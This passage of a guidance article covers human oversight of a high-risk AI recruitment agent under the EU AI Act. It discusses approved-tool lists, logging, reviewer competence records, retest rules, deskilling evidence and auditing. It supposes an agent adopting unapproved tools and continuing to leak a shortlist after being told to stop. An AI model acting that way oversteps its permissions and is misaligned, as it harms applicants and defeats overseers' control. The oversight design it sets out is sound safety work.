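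Providers also need information from their own suppliers. Article 25(4), as amended, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches now fall under the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

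The agreement is there to help the provider comply, so the information can stop with the provider. Suppose the parser's supplier tells the provider that "N/A" sometimes means an unreadable date. The provider must tell the employer if this counts as a known circumstance that affects accuracy. It plainly does, but a provider in a hurry could miss it, and the employer would have no contract with the parser's supplier under which to ask.

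An agent that picks its own tools can change the system without anyone being notified. Suppose the recruitment agent starts using an online service that converts foreign grades. The service's owner has signed nothing, gives no version number and will not announce changes. The configuration on every reviewer's record is now wrong, although nobody at the employer or the provider changed anything. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

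The practical solution is a list of approved tools, enforced outside the model, that blocks and logs every call to anything else. This makes the agent less resourceful and requires someone to consider each request for a new tool, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for a system that rejects job applicants.

*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and "substantial modifications", which are roughly unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. They must also help deployers monitor the system.

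The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went to DIN and Europe's other national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its only heading about the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification, so a recruitment log might satisfy the standard without showing who approved a rejection. The employer should ask for every entry to record the reviewer, the system's configuration, whether the reviewer opened the CV, the decision and the time.

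### A sample record

No law prescribes a format for recording an overseer's competence. The example record below is for a fictional reviewer who took the test described earlier. It assumes the employer now holds rejections until the next morning.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and role | Jana Horvat, application reviewer |
| Authority | May correct fields, override scores, hold all outgoing emails and pause any component without asking; needs a colleague's agreement to release a held batch |
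| Configuration covered | R-14, in use since 2 November 2026: parser 3.2, scoring model 5.1, two checkers, prompt templates version 9, criteria file of 30 October; the agent can read applicant records, write the ranked list and send email; rejections leave at 9 a.m. the next working day |
| Decisions covered | Single reviews and holds on rejections, for office vacancies, with CVs in English or German |
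| Working conditions | At most 72 reviews a shift; original CV on the screen; access to the mail queue; developer on call |
| Queue test, 16–19 November 2026, first attempt | Errors along a chain 10 of 10; mismatched assumptions 10 of 10; shared weaknesses 9 of 9; false alarms 9 of 259 |
| Incidents, 20 November 2026 | Feedback loop, accumulated changes and unclear responsibility: passed. Joint permissions: failed, because she told the agent to stop but left it able to send |
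| Timed stops | 5 of 5 before the emails left |
| Assessor | An outside examiner, who set the pass mark before the test and does not report to the head of recruitment |
| Restrictions | Works only on shifts with a reviewer who has passed the joint-permissions incident |
| Expires | 20 November 2027 |
| Suspended by | A change that calls for a retest; fewer than ten review shifts in a quarter; a missed-fault rate above the agreed limit; loss of any of the working conditions |

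The failed incident is the most useful line in the record. If the record showed only "passed", a manager might put her alone on a late shift, where an agent leaking a shortlist would keep leaking it. Listing the categories separately also keeps anyone from taking her perfect total as proof of a 90% detection rate in each one.

The entries on authority and working conditions protect her as well as the employer. If she misses a fault on a day when she does 110 reviews, the record shows that nobody had authorised her to work at that pace.

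A course certificate would supply only the name and a date for the same form. A certificate with a graded exam adds evidence of knowledge, but still leaves the configuration, the false alarms and the stops blank. Neither certificate is about the specific system, so a change to that system can't invalidate it. Employers should still keep certificates, because the AI Act lists training alongside competence and a certificate is decent evidence of training.

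### Who should vouch for the overseer

An employer can authorise its own reviewers, send them on the provider's course, or rely on an independent body that certifies people. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for such bodies, requires them to base each certificate on an analysis of the job, set how long it is valid, be able to suspend or withdraw it, and protect their examiners' impartiality, particularly where the same organisation also sells training.

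| | Employer's authorisation | Provider's course | Certification under ISO/IEC 17024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can test | The exact configuration in use | The provider's standard product | Tasks common to many employers |
| Main strength | Fits the actual job | Knowledge of how the product fails | Independence |
| Main weakness | The employer needs the post filled | The provider wants satisfied customers | Too general, and slow to change |
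| After an update | The employer can retest before release | Depends on the provider's timetable | Probably unchanged until the next revision |

A certification body could in principle write a scheme for a single composed system. This might be worthwhile for a recruitment product with thousands of overseers who all use nearly the same configuration, but no body would recover its costs on a combination that exists at one firm and has two reviewers.

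The certificates now on sale are much more general. The IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional exam uses multiple-choice questions about how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI audit for people who already hold an auditing qualification. Other courses certify people to audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These qualifications suit compliance officers and auditors, but none requires a candidate to find a fault in a running system, and no certificate appears to cover a specific composed system.

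Europe's standards bodies can write competence requirements for a named AI role, as their draft for AI ethicists shows, but there is no equivalent for overseers. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is a 26-page draft that finished its comment period in December 2025 and is due for publication in July 2027.

Of the three, only the employer's own authorisation can name the configuration, so it should be the one that counts, as long as an outsider sets the pass mark.

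### What aviation learned about system changes

To fly an airliner, a pilot needs both a licence and a *type rating*, a qualification for that type of aircraft. Several versions of an aircraft may share one rating, and pilots who move between them take *differences training*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this training from A to E. Level A can be a handout, level B can be a computer course, and level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

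The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly training decisions can go when the description of a change is incomplete. The MAX shared a type rating with the older 737, and the FAA set the differences training at level B, so pilots could qualify without a simulator session. But the MAX had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, it admitted that it had misled the FAA group responsible for the training level about when MCAS could operate.

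In October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died in the crash. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and how to respond to it. In March 2019, a false reading triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Investigators found several causes, including maintenance errors in the Lion Air case. In November 2020, the FAA let the MAX return to service with software that compares both sensors and required simulator training for pilots.

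The second crash matters most for anyone sorting changes into categories. Pilots had received written notice by then, but this was not enough for a failure that came with several misleading warnings and left very little time. The remedy also began with the design. Comparing the sensors took much of the burden off the pilots before anyone trained them.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the change as minor, because airlines save money when pilots don't need simulator time. An AI provider that advertises "no retraining needed" has the same incentive. The employer should ask what each component can now do, and on what input, and make its own decision about training.

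The comparison is limited because a new version of an airliner appears every decade or so, under a regulator's oversight, whereas a scoring model may change every month.

### Notice, briefing or retest

A change to the recruitment system can call for a written notice, a briefing in which reviewers see examples and ask questions, or a retest. No standard sets out how to choose among them. The sorting below is based on which line of the competence record might no longer be true.

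| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on a button or in the rejection email | Notice | No component receives or does anything different |
| New wording in a prompt template or the criteria file | Briefing; retest if many scores move | The parts are the same, but the scoring may not be |
| New version of the scoring model | Retest with seeded faults in the queue | The model may make errors the reviewer has never met, or guess where the old one gave no answer |
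| New tool that only reads data | Briefing and a short exercise | There is a new handover where values can change meaning |
| New tool that can act outside the system | Retest on incidents and stops | There is a new kind of harm and a new thing to stop |
| Wider permissions for the agent | Retest on incidents and stops, before anyone grants them | Old permissions may become dangerous in combination, and the stop button may no longer be enough |

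Wider permissions are easy to underrate because granting them takes one click and changes no scores. If the agent gains the right to delete applicant records, a reviewer who has only held back emails has never practised stopping a deletion, which is now the worst thing the agent can do.

The technician can rerun 300 old applications to check whether a new prompt changes any decisions. If none change, a briefing is probably enough. The results should always be compared with those from the configuration named on the record, not the previous version, to catch gradual drift.

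If a provider planned a new scoring model in advance and documented it in the original assessment, the update may not count as a substantial modification under the law. The reviewers would still need a retest, because the documentation doesn't show whether they can spot the new model's mistakes.

The full queue test takes four shifts, so if the provider replaced the model every month, each reviewer would spend 48 of about 220 working days a year on retesting. The 14-fault version takes two shifts, or 24 days a year, but supports a weaker claim. The employer could instead accept new models once a quarter and run the full test each time, which would take 16 days a year. The quarterly plan looks better, but it depends on a contract that lets the employer stay on an old version. Urgent security fixes would have to be an exception.

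A new model suspends every reviewer's record at once, so an employer that installs it on Monday has no authorised reviewers until Friday. The employer should run the new version on the copy first and switch over only when two people have passed. During each test, one of them will be away from the queue and the other can't keep up alone, so the employer needs a third qualified person or must slow the system down on those days.

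### Whether the skill fades

A record can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because the reviewer gets worse. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

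The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

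This was an observational study of past records, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors might well find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a good quarter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

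The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill and called the Polish result an early signal. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), didn't reproduce it. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. The rate for the less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not significant after adjustment, though some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

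Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for the recruitment employer, whose reviewers see scores every day and have to think independently in between, much like the Polish doctors. Neither study measured whether doctors got worse at the overseer's job of catching the software's mistakes.

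*The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum article whose author writes in a personal capacity, makes a much broader claim. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. Better AI would then weaken oversight, because people would have fewer chances to use their judgement. In one of its examples, a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

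The mechanism is plausible, but the article's figures mostly show that AI has improved at exam questions and programming, and they don't show that people have become worse. The article's standard, whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI, also doesn't suit every system. A recruitment reviewer should be able to judge a CV alone. But where a system does things no person can, an overseer can only check its evidence, limits and effects, and should stay in practice at those checks.

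### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system and rules that demand a demonstrated ability to override it. Both are cheap enough to adopt on uncertain evidence. Two reviewers have about two spare hours a day between them, which the employer could use in three ways:

- Hide the score in 12 cases a day until the reviewer has written down a judgement. At three extra minutes each, this costs 36 minutes.
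- Give each reviewer one seeded fault a day, for a total of ten minutes. The orchestrator must remove these fictional applicants before ranking.
- Have each reviewer spend half a day a month assessing applications with no AI at all. On each of those days, about a dozen ordinary reviews would have to wait.

Together these use about half of the spare time, which the employer could otherwise spend on supervising trainees.

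The daily fault probably gives the most useful evidence for the effort involved. After 29 shifts, or about six weeks, it has produced as many results as the original queue test, under ordinary working conditions. A falling detection rate would be a much better reason to suspend a record than a fixed expiry date. The one-year expiry in the sample record is a guess, because no study has measured how long this skill lasts. It is still useful as a fallback for reviewers who have been ill or moved to other work, just as American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts.

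### How an auditor would check the record

An auditor could start by choosing a past date without warning. The shift roster shows who was on duty, and the configuration history shows which system was running. Every reviewer on the roster should have held a valid record for that configuration, and the employer should have followed any restrictions in it. If Jana Horvat worked alone that afternoon, the employer had recorded her restriction properly but not followed it.

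The auditor should check the logs next. They may show a reviewer approving cases while the roster lists them as on holiday, which suggests a shared password. They may also show approvals that took eight seconds, or reviewers who had stopped opening CVs. The auditor should not wait too long, because the European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for only six months unless other law or the system's purpose requires longer. A competence record valid for a year will last longer than the logs behind it, so the employer should keep a sample of them for as long as the record is valid.

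Override rates can be compared with an expected rate. By the earlier estimates, about 13 of each day's 120 reviews contain a fault. Reviewers who find 90% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases would override the system about 17 times a day. If they override it only once a day, the system may have become far better than expected, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the cases.

To estimate what share of faults reviewers find, the auditor can take 200 approved cases and ask a qualified person to review them again without seeing the score or the first decision. Reviewers who find 90% of faults should have let through two or three, while those who find half would have let through about 12. The second reviewer will also miss some, so the auditor should treat the count as a minimum and add known cases from complaints and supplier reports.

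AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* includes a self-assessment questionnaire that can help an employer prepare for this check. The questionnaire can't replace the check, because the people who fill it in usually also wrote the records.

An auditor can see some signs that competence checks are only a formality before opening a log. For example, everyone may have passed at the first attempt with the same score, or the records may list a model that the provider withdrew in spring. The system may have had nine updates without any record being suspended, or the assessor may be the manager who writes the roster. The auditor can also ask a reviewer to hold the outgoing emails on the test copy, which takes five minutes and may be enough to show whether the records reflect real competence.

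All of this produces detailed data about individual employees, and the law limits how the employer may use it. EU data protection law requires the employer to state a purpose and to use no more data than that purpose needs. An employer that keeps logs for safety can't automatically use them to decide bonuses, and in some countries, including Germany, the works council has a say in systems that can monitor staff. Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. If the employer bought an AI tool to score its reviewers' performance from the logs, that tool would probably also be high-risk and need its own overseers.

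There are also practical reasons for restraint. Reviewers who know that a low override rate counts against them will override sound cases, and those who fear punishment for missing a fault will not report the faults they miss. The auditor can use code numbers for most of the work and ask for a name only when one person's results call for a retest. The employer should agree in advance to respond to a bad result by first checking the reviewer's screen, hours and queue, and then providing training. It should not set a target for overrides.
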